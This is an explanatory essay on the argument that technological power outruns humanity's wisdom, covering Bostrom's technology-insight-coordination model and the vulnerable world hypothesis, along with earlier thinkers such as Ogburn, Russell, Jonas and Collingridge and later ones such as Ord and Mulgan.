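# The gap between technological capability and the wisdom to govern it, as an argument for precaution

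## The idea that power outruns judgement

Philosophers, scientists and politicians have long worried that technology grows more powerful faster than people learn to decide what to do with it. Some argue that this gap is itself dangerous and a reason for extra care with any technology that could transform the world. The best-known recent version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, he wrote that faced with such a prospect "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb".

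The argument is that people's technological capability grows quickly, while their judgement and their ability to agree on a course of action grow more slowly, if at all. On this view, an irreparable mistake becomes more likely as the gap widens.

In Bostrom's analogy, a single child holding a bomb could put it down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult, so sooner or later one of them will press the button out of curiosity. The danger comes both from the children's immaturity and from their number, because the good sense of most of them is no protection against the rest. Bostrom concluded that the right attitude was probably "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can". The economist Rufus Pollock objected in his notes on the book that Bostrom had given up on social coordination within a single passage,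 although it was the obvious way to the best outcome.

Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He does not oppose technology. In John Thornhill's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), a Financial Times profile, he said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence, and asked for his life-extension pill "right away".

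### The terms

*Capability* means what a society's technology allows its members to do, for good or harm. The same technology often allows both. As Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the biotechnology that might let someone design a virus as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV would also yield better diagnostics and vaccines.

*Insight* is Bostrom's word for knowledge and sound judgement about how to use capabilities. *Coordination* is the ability of people and states to agree on a course of action and keep to it. Failures of coordination include wars, arms races and free-riding, in which each country leaves the others to provide something they all need. Insight and coordination together make up *wisdom*, and *the gap* is how far wisdom falls short of what present capability requires.

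The argument is about wisdom relative to power, so it doesn't need people to be getting worse. If power keeps growing, the gap can widen while people stay as foolish as they were, or even while they grow a little wiser every year. A foolish society with only stone axes could do itself little harm. *Wisdom Gap*, Life Itself's collection of quotations on the theme, reproduces a similar remark by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener thought that a poor understanding of human purposes used to do limited damage because "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".

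Bostrom sometimes uses "wisdom" more narrowly. In *Superintelligence* he glosses it as "the ability to get the important things approximately right" and distinguishes it from intelligence. He imagines an enormous, efficiently coordinated organisation of knowledge workers who can run almost any business and invent almost any technology. They might still get a few big questions wrong, neglect the risks to their own survival, grow explosively for a short while and collapse. He also observes that humanity is neither wise nor a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making agent at the top. In that passage "wise" refers to judgement, and coordination comes from the singleton. A civilisation with both could postpone synthetic biology or machine intelligence while it improved its education and its collective decision-making.

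An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that killed most people wouldn't qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, though some outcomes that kill far fewer people would. The philosopher Toby Ord described two outcomes short of extinction to the Los Angeles Review of Books: a collapse that ruins the environment and reduces people to foraging for ever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can escape.

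The gap matters most for existential risk, judging by a fairly crude inference from the historical record. Bostrom argues that humanity has survived volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe it out soon. It has no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons or designer pathogens. The greatest risks therefore come from human activity, mostly from technologies not yet developed.

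### Three ways to lack wisdom

Someone who says humanity lacks the wisdom for a technology may mean that people don't know what it will do, that they don't know what is worth wanting, or that they know enough about both but still can't act together. Writers on the subject shift between these meanings, and an argument that works for one can fail badly for another.

Ignorance of consequences is the easiest kind to illustrate. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, dismissed the idea of drawing energy from the atom as "moonshine". By the next day, as Thornhill retells the story, Leo Szilard had worked out in principle how to do it. Research and experience usually reduce this kind of ignorance, but experience is less help where people might not recover from the first serious error.

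Research on a technology cannot settle the moral question of what people ought to use it for. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, because no ethical theory has majority support among them. He adds that every past age held moral beliefs that now look glaringly deficient (medieval Europeans considered watching torture respectable entertainment), and that it would be surprising if the present were the exception. Martin Luther King made a similar point in his 1964 Nobel lecture, quoting Thoreau's phrase "improved means to an unimproved end". A University of Edinburgh essay on Covid-19 likened technical expertise without moral and political knowledge to an expensive life raft with no compass, map or paddle. A society without that knowledge might predict its inventions perfectly and govern them smoothly, yet use them to pursue goals that aren't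 worthwhile.

Collective action can fail even when no one is ignorant. Two states in an arms race may both understand the danger and prefer that everyone stop, yet each carries on because stopping alone would leave it exposed. John von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, attributed the whole problem to this kind of failure in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*. He argued that industrial power had had a safety margin since the mid-eighteenth century because it could spread over more territory and larger political units. By the 1950s, there was no room left to expand, and the technologies had outgrown the states that held them. Von Neumann denied that the resulting crisis came from accidents or human error.

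The diagnosis affects what a delay could achieve. Extra years reduce ignorance of consequences if researchers spend them on the right questions. They help with coordination only if governments negotiate in the meantime. Nobody knows how many years progress in moral philosophy would take. A reckless war or a failed climate treaty is also weaker evidence for the gap than it looks, because it may show that states can't cooperate without showing whether they understand what they are doing.

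### Earlier versions of the worry

The idea predates Bostrom. In *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder*, a Carnegie Council interview, the policy scholar Geoff Mulgan says that people have been discussing for 100 or 150 years how technology advances without the wisdom it requires. The earlier authors did not all agree, and several of them added points that the argument still relies on.

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn described how such a gap arises. The parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one requires changes in the rest, which come after a delay he called *cultural lag*. In modern times technology usually changes first and institutions follow. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that he regarded most social problems as symptoms of this lag. His standard example, according to the encyclopedia entry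 *Cultural Lag*, was the car, which could go much faster than roads allowed until road-building customs caught up. Ogburn thought other parts of a culture could also lead, as religion did in India in the early years of Buddhism.

Ogburn also examined a popular theory of his day, that modern people are cave men trying to live in a city. The biologist E. O. Wilson put the idea in its most quoted form in 2012, when he described a civilisation with "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". Ogburn accepted that human heredity had probably changed very little since the last ice age, but he denied that maladjustment followed, because culture can adapt to human nature and changes far faster than genes do. If the shortfall lies in institutions, people can work on it, whereas a shortfall in inherited emotions will last as long as human biology stays the same.

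Critics had a point when they attacked cultural lag as subjective, because someone has to decide which part of a culture is behind and what catching up would look like. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the concept's long life to this weakness, which let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. The idea faded with the decline of progressivist social theory, then revived briefly when atomic power arrived. Anyone who speaks of a gap between capability and wisdom faces the same problem, because neither has an agreed unit of measurement.

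Bertrand Russell was gloomier and worried mainly about motives. His *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) answered the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had described an attractive future in which scientific discoveries were used to promote happiness. Russell's long experience of statesmen led him to expect that science would instead serve the power of dominant groups. He thought better knowledge wouldn't help, because science had given people no more self-control or kindliness than before. In his closing pages he considered a drug that would make people kind, but objected that only people who were already kind would choose to administer it. Physiologists who weren't kind would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Most proposals for making humanity wiser by technical means face the same objection, because people with today's motives must decide to use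 them.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that human action had come to reach further than human foresight, so recognising one's own ignorance had become part of the duty to act well. He proposed a moral rule that when predictions conflict and the stakes are very high, people should give more weight to the bad prediction than to the good one. This is close to a precautionary principle, one of a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.

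In 1980 David Collingridge added a point about timing. Early in a technology's life people can still change it cheaply, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. It is a reason not to wait for proof of harm, since waiting makes change harder. It is almost as strong a reason to avoid confident early regulation, because people know least about a technology when they have the most control over it.

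Rules change more slowly than the technologies they govern, which legal scholars and policy researchers call the *pacing problem*. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists several causes besides the difficulty of prediction. Developers know more about their products than regulators do. Technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments and so hire the most able people. Interest groups lobby to keep the subsidies and loopholes that benefit them, which makes experimental policy especially hard to pass. The paper draws a historical parallel with a cluster of deaths in New York City in the late nineteenth century, when alternating-current power lines proliferated without regulation. New York survived, and slow regulation is tolerable where a city can recover from the harm and then write the rules.

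The astronomer Carl Sagan applied this idea to human survival in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), arguing that many of the dangers humanity faces arise because it has become more powerful without becoming proportionately wiser.

### Ord's precipice and the "wisdom gap"

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, argued that humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when its power to destroy itself began to exceed its wisdom and restraint. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with almost all of the risk coming from human activity. He also estimated that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its gross product on targeted efforts to reduce such risks. The one in six is his considered judgement, not a measured frequency, so readers who doubt it can reasonably give more weight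 to the spending figure. Ord expects the period to end within a few centuries, through either catastrophe or greater self-control.

Other writers use the phrase "wisdom gap". In *Bridging the Wisdom Gap*, Mulgan and Pollock (2020) proposed a research programme on how people and societies become wiser. They compared humanity to "five year olds suddenly handed machine guns", an image very close to Bostrom's, but their concerns are broader than his and include inequality, mental health and food choices as well as runaway AI and climate catastrophe. They deliberately avoided a simple definition of wisdom, though they expected it to include both making good choices and being able to act on them, which corresponds roughly to insight and coordination.

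Mulgan and Pollock's essay includes a sketch of two rising curves, a steeper one for technological and social complexity and a flatter one for the capacity to manage it. They say that the exact shapes may differ and that wisdom might even be falling; they insist only that the gap is growing. Their evidence is the worsening state of the climate and of mental health, which is suggestive at best, since either could worsen for reasons that have little to do with wisdom.

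Technological capability also affects wisdom. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) agrees that powerful tools may arrive before society knows how to use them, but notes that some technologies spread wisdom, as the internet did by making Wikipedia possible. Mulgan (2021), in *Loops for Wisdom*, suspects that easy access to so much information has had the opposite effect, because instant answers leave people with less need to reflect.

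Mulgan also raises a deeper difficulty, perhaps unintentionally. He follows Aristotle in holding that people can confirm practical wisdom only by making choices and seeing, step by step, how they turn out. If that is right, wisdom about existential risks will be unusually hard to gain. Nobody has watched a civilisation destroy its whole future and learned from it, so people would have to learn from smaller disasters and near misses, and hope that the lessons carry over.

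Bostrom wrote of a mismatch in 2014, but the label "wisdom gap" is not his own. His 2013 diagram showed technology, insight and coordination as separate quantities, any of which could advance without the others.

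## Bostrom's model of technology, insight and coordination

Bostrom drew that diagram for *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, 2013). In most of the article, he argues that altruists should give priority to preventing existential catastrophe, mainly because the future could be so large. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least ten million billion lives. In a short passage headed "Keeping our options alive", he reaches a similar conclusion from the possibility that people don't know what a good future would be, without relying on the number of future lives.

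### Why keep options open

Suppose a completely reliable genie offers to grant humanity any wish about its future, and everyone agrees on what to ask for. Bostrom points out that even with the problems of technology and coordination solved, a serious existential risk remains, because humanity might choose a future that looks better than every alternative at the time but turns out to be dismal.

Philosophers call this kind of doubt about what is worth wanting *moral uncertainty*. If people can't yet even imagine the best outcomes, as Bostrom thinks possible, they have a lot to gain from being able to decide later, with better judgement. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*. Someone unsure whether to demolish an old house can wait and demolish it next year, but can't bring it back once it is gone. Extinction would close off every option, and an inescapable tyranny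 would close off nearly all of them, so people who disagree about the purpose of the future have a common reason to prevent both. Bostrom concludes that the best available plan is to ensure that there is a future humanity "with great powers and a propensity to use them wisely".

He names four conditions that this later humanity should meet:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than people have now;
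- a far greater ability to solve global coordination problems;
- far greater technological capabilities and physical resources;
- values that have not become corrupted along the way, and have improved if possible.

Technology and coordination widen the range of options. People can't choose a world without cancer until someone can cure it, or one without nuclear weapons until states can trust one another to disarm. Insight lets people predict where each option leads and understand how it would affect the things they care about. The condition on values matters because a society that met every other condition could correctly identify an excellent future and still not want it.

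The philosopher William MacAskill has since proposed a similar goal, which he calls *viatopia* in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Viatopia is a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Similarly, walkers lost in the wilderness may not know where they ought to end up, but they know to get to higher ground. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, technological capability, the ability to avoid war, a very low risk of catastrophe and institutions that help people reflect on their values. One reader replied that ordinary reformers already work for most of these things, and asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. Bostrom's model suggests that they would differ when a useful technology arrives. A reformer who takes problems one at a time will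 welcome it immediately, while someone following Bostrom will also ask what needs to be in place first.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* sets out a weakness in the argument from option value. Keeping civilisation going lets later generations correct its course only if they have both the power and the will to do so. In the worst futures they would have neither, since a world run by people who could reflect carefully and change direction together would probably not have become so bad. This is a strong objection to treating survival as sufficient, but a weaker one to Bostrom's view, since he also asks for judgement and sound values, and counts an irreparably flawed future as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. He adds in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, for the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured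 doing so, but only once it had the wisdom not to use them by mistake.

This reply only partly answers the objection. Whoever is in control later will choose among the options, and a person today has no guarantee of approving their choice. It is also hard to see how people could check whether their own values meet the condition, since people whose values had become corrupted might well describe the change as an improvement.

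### Why the order matters

Bostrom's diagram has three axes. He marks humanity's current position as a point and shows a region where all three quantities are high and humanity would be safe. Dangerous regions lie between the two. A path through this space represents a possible history of humanity. Values have no axis, so a civilisation could presumably reach high levels of all three quantities and still fail the fourth condition.

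Bostrom writes that humanity ultimately needs more technology, insight and coordination, but that the shortest path there may not be the best, because a civilisation that gains certain technological capabilities before it has enough insight and coordination might always be doomed. In his example, someone discovers a technology that gives immense destructive power to a large number of individuals, and there is no effective defence against it and no way to keep it from people who would misuse it. As with the children and their triggers, someone will eventually use it, so the civilisation cannot last.

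In that argument, insight and coordination affect whether a discovery leads to disaster. With more insight, researchers might have recognised the danger early and kept the discovery quiet, or worked on a defence first. With more coordination, states might have controlled access to the materials. The same invention could therefore be fatal to one civilisation but manageable for another that made it later.

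Bostrom's historical example is the atomic bomb, which could have been such an invention if it had not required rare and expensive fissile material. He attributes this to luck, and compares continued invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one. In 2013 he claimed only that things "could turn out" this way, but that possibility is enough to undermine the common assumption that, because the best futures need a great deal of technology, each new technology brings them closer.

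A small example with invented numbers shows how the order could matter. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 10, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction becomes possible once technology reaches 6. A civilisation is in danger from then on until insight and coordination have both reached 6 as well. Two civilisations start from the same position and finish in the same position:

| Stage | Civilisation A: technology, insight, coordination | Civilisation B: technology, insight, coordination |
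|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Middle | 8, 3, 3 | 4, 7, 7 |
| End | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

Civilisation A can build the weapon while its insight and coordination are still below 3. Civilisation B raises both to 7 before its technology passes 4, so it never enters the dangerous region. If A spends fifty years in that region with a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, its chance of surviving is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. If A is lucky, it ends up in the same position as B, and its citizens may take their survival as proof that the route was safe.

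A third civilisation could take the straight line, raising all three quantities steadily. When its technology reaches 6, its insight and coordination are at 5.5, so it passes through the edge of the dangerous region for one fourteenth of the journey. If the journey takes seventy years, it is exposed for five years and has a 95 per cent chance of survival. The straight line is much better than A's path but still worse than B's detour. Different invented numbers would give a different ranking, and a straight line that missed the region altogether would be both the shortest path and a safe one.

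Bostrom also denies that more coordination or insight is always good. Coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world population, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would bring its own existential risks, such as a permanent repressive regime. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a related hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and permanently reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a surviving free civilisation is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. The paper uses this case to argue against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable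 outcome, which would favour the government. The case also shows why a society might want some insight into what makes a future good before it builds institutions that it can't undo.

### The rocket in midair

Bostrom uses an analogy to argue that staying where it is may not be humanity's safest option, even if dangerous regions lie ahead. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, until wind and weather eventually destroy it, and a rocket in space can coast for even longer. A rocket in midair with its engines burning can't stay there for long. The crew could cut fuel consumption until the rocket just hovered, which would keep it in place for longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity.

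Hovering makes the rocket's *state* more sustainable because it can stay there longer. Escaping puts it on a sustainable *trajectory*, which passes through a less sustainable state on the way to a much better one. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, and thinks people concerned with sustainability should aim for a trajectory with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The usual ideal of sustainability, using no more resources than nature replaces, resembles hovering. When he repeated the analogy in his 2014 talk *Crucial considerations*, he added that he was not recommending that people burn as much fossil fuel as possible.

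This trajectory leads to *technological maturity*, Bostrom's term for capabilities close to the greatest that anyone could feasibly achieve. If humanity survived but never reached it, that would be permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. In this model, a permanent halt to technology is therefore a failure, but not necessarily a temporary one. Unlike a hovering rocket, which only loses fuel, a civilisation that waits can use the time to gain insight and coordination.

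The rocket analogy and the diagram support slightly different conclusions. The rocket's crew choose only how much thrust to use, and in the story more is better. The diagram concerns the direction of travel, and a civilisation can go wrong by moving quickly along the wrong axis. Bostrom acknowledges part of this difference when he notes that engineers can calculate a rocket's optimum rate of fuel consumption, while the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

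### What the model leaves open

Bostrom gives the axes no units, so anyone who tries to quantify the gap has to choose the measures. He also doesn't map the dangerous regions, so the diagram doesn't show how large they are, whether humanity is already inside one, or whether any path avoids them all.

In the later paper *State space of x-risk trajectories*, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson of the research group Convergence tried to set out what a usable version of Bostrom's model would need. They replaced his axes with two distances, one from a permanently safe future and one from a permanent catastrophe. A user must choose a measure of distance (they suggest hours of work, computing time or probability, among others), then estimate the world's position and how fast it is moving, with a range of uncertainty around each. They admit that nobody knows the world's coordinates, but their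 model does help show where people disagree. Two researchers may agree on how much a safety programme would change humanity's course and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one of them thinks catastrophe is so close that the change would come too late.

The model has no units or map, so it gives no rule for choosing a path, and it doesn't imply that technology should slow down in general. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord illustrates the difference between speed and order by imagining that every kind of progress, moral and institutional as well as technical, jumps ahead by a year. In Bostrom's terms, humanity would follow the same path through the same regions, but sooner.

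Whether advancing all progress by a year would be good depends on what eventually ends human history. Suppose the quality of life would be 1 this year, then 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10, after which everyone dies. If an asteroid arrives on a fixed date, jumping ahead by a year gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14. If an invention causes the end, it also comes a year early, and people get only 2, 3 and 4, a total of 9. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. Bostrom's argument about order supports a different intervention, advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, which changes the path itself.

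The aim of keeping options open gives some guidance on what to do first. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists four ways to pursue it: preventing autocracy after the arrival of advanced AI, governing the use of space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing any runaway growth in machine intelligence. Only the last involves slowing a technology.

Bostrom was unsure how far such reasoning applies. In *Crucial considerations*, he said that more international peace and cooperation looked good, but he found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth would make humanity safer or less safe. He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to type in every address. This small improvement saves time, but it might also speed up AI research very slightly. Bostrom thought this could be its main effect on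 the world and could make it harmful on balance.

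## How one invention could outrun governance

Bostrom's article gave only one example of what might lie in the dangerous regions of his diagram, a cheap weapon that anyone could use. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) worked out that case in detail and added several others in which an invention ruins the civilisation that made it.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

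Inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some societies. Bostrom suggests that European technologies of ocean travel and warfare were in effect a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He knows of no civilisation destroyed outright by its own inventions, though some local populations may have come close by cutting down the forests they depended on.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom illustrates a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, by changing one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, as he really did, but in this history a nuclear bomb needs only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard sees that he must keep this secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he stays silent,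 physics advances until any inventive student can work it out.

Suppose Szilard wins over Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments. The physicists who lose their jobs have reason to wonder what the government is hiding, and some guess. Others abroad make the discovery independently.

The government could restrict the ingredients instead. Modern society can't do without metal, but the government could outlaw glass and seize batteries. People would hide some, and broken panes would remain for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, extortionists, nihilists and curious people destroy many cities, people abandon the rest, and the state enforces its ban with paid informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until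 nobody has the means to build another bomb. If the survivors learned to make glass and electricity again, the danger would return.

The scarcity of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) prevented this. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), points out that the energy itself is cheap. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money. Szilard could not have known in 1933 that the material would be so much harder to get than the energy.

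### What the hypothesis claims

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". It allows one exception, for a civilisation that has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
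- *Limited global governance.* The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* There are many actors, and a good number of them pursue money, power or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom also applies the idea within states, since even well-run ones fail to prevent every murder. Civilisation survives these failures because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

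"Devastation" is also defined exactly, as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression reduced world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

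Devastation in this sense can fall short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but sets it aside, because he wants to know when a threat would justify far stronger policing and global governance. He thinks people who dislike both might accept them to prevent something well short of extinction. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue about extinction therefore also has to show that the devastation could cause it.

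Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable, given the evidence, "to be at all confident that VWH is false". This position is modest enough that someone who gave the hypothesis a one-in-five chance of being true could agree with it.

The hypothesis also does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability begins when people discover the dangerous technology and ends if they later find an affordable defence. If no defence is possible, as may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable, and its safety depends on how people govern the technology.

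### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why, and labels the types 1, 2a, 2b and 0.

*Type 1, "easy nukes"*, is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities might escape. If the same team could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough. Hardly anyone in such a world wants cities destroyed, so it mainly lacks coordination, meaning a way to make a nearly universal agreement bind everyone. Insight would help earlier, if researchers recognised the danger before they published.

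In Type 2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use a weapon. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, once each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines mattered most, because an attacker couldn't expect to find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, nuclear explosions disable other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would then destroy the other side and survive fairly well. Each government might attack out of fear that the other was about to. As in an arms race, they lack coordination. Bostrom remarks that the same weapons would be much less alarming if the two rivals got on as well as Finland and Sweden do.

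*Type 2b, "worse global warming"*, doesn't require a powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a world where the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that it is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3, and where fossil fuels are cheaper and more abundant. Each driver or factory would do negligible harm, but together they would devastate civilisation.

Altruism offers little protection here, as Bostrom shows with a simple case. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income, and civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. He thinks half the world might take it even when *X* is below 1 per cent. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to persuade them, that would avert disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. Coordination is again missing, this time among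 billions of people and their governments. Insight may be missing too if the damage stays invisible for decades while the gases build up.

*Type 0* is a hidden risk of accident that people lack the insight to see. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatonnes, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute, but the other contributed even more. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

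Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which well-coordinated decision-makers would still have gone ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risk. If the scientists of 1945 had known that there was a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question, they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get there first. Bostrom would class the resulting accident as Type 2a rather than Type 0, because a race had pushed them into the test.

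His cleaner example is a particle accelerator that accidentally produces "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that convert everything they touch, and eventually the whole planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but a mistake in the calculation is much more likely to cause disaster than bad luck at the stated odds. CERN scientists once argued that the risk was provably small or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that these arguments would meet much stronger resistance today. The paper also warns against the opposite error, known as *Pascal's mugging*, in which wildly improbable disasters dominate rational decision-making because each would be so terrible. Before acting on such a scenario, people should have good grounds for a minimum probability and should check how many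 other scenarios deserve as much attention.

### One person in a million

The case for Type 1 depends on a number. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and can't be deterred. One in a million of eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them destroyed one city, and each attack killed 200,000 people (an invented figure), 1.6 billion people would die. The result falls quickly as the assumed fraction falls:

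| Undeterrable people | Number in the world | Deaths at 200,000 each | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1.6 billion | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 160 million | 2 per cent |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 16 million | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1.6 million | 0.02 per cent |

Only the top row passes Bostrom's threshold for deaths, although losing 800 cities might well halve the world's output.

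If *f* is the undeterrable fraction of the population and *d* is the number of people each attacker kills, deaths reach the threshold of 15 per cent of humanity when *f* × *d* is at least 0.15, whatever the size of the world population. If one person in a million is undeterrable, each attacker must kill 150,000 people to reach the threshold. If the fraction is one in ten million, each must kill 1.5 million. If only a tenth of those who want to attack succeed, each successful attacker must kill ten times as many.

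If a weapon needs only one user, the world is likely to contain someone willing to use it even if such people are extremely rare. If one person in a billion were willing, the expected number among 8 billion people would be eight, and the chance of there being none would be about 3 in 10,000, assuming they arise independently. The fraction would have to fall to one in 80 billion before the chance of at least one dropped to about 10 per cent.

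Nobody knows in advance how powerful a black ball would be, so Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 by only 5 or 10 per cent. He treats it as about equally likely that a new weapon would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range spans about four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers shifts the result by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8 per cent of the range. The residual is decisive in the table because the weapon's power is fixed there.

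The arithmetic also assumes that people who want to destroy the world can do so alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but doubt that they can do it. A lone individual currently has far less chance than a group, and members of a group usually have to share the motive. If one person in a million has that motive, the chance that five people picked at random all have it is one in 10³⁰. Extremists don't meet at random, however. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited followers and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people.

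Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or global collapse in the near to medium term. This is a good reason not to treat the 8,000 as a present danger. It doesn't refute Bostrom, because his Type 1 begins only once a technology is easy enough for such people to use, but the world may be further from that point than the arithmetic implies.

The fraction may also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about terrorists, though the claim may still be right. Resisting totalitarianism is worthwhile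 anyway, but by Bostrom's reckoning even a large fall in the number of such people would reduce the risk only a little. Ćirković himself expects resisting totalitarianism to give civilisation more time.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in technology believed small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but he had never seen a data series that showed such a trend. He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of weapons' lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal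 per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

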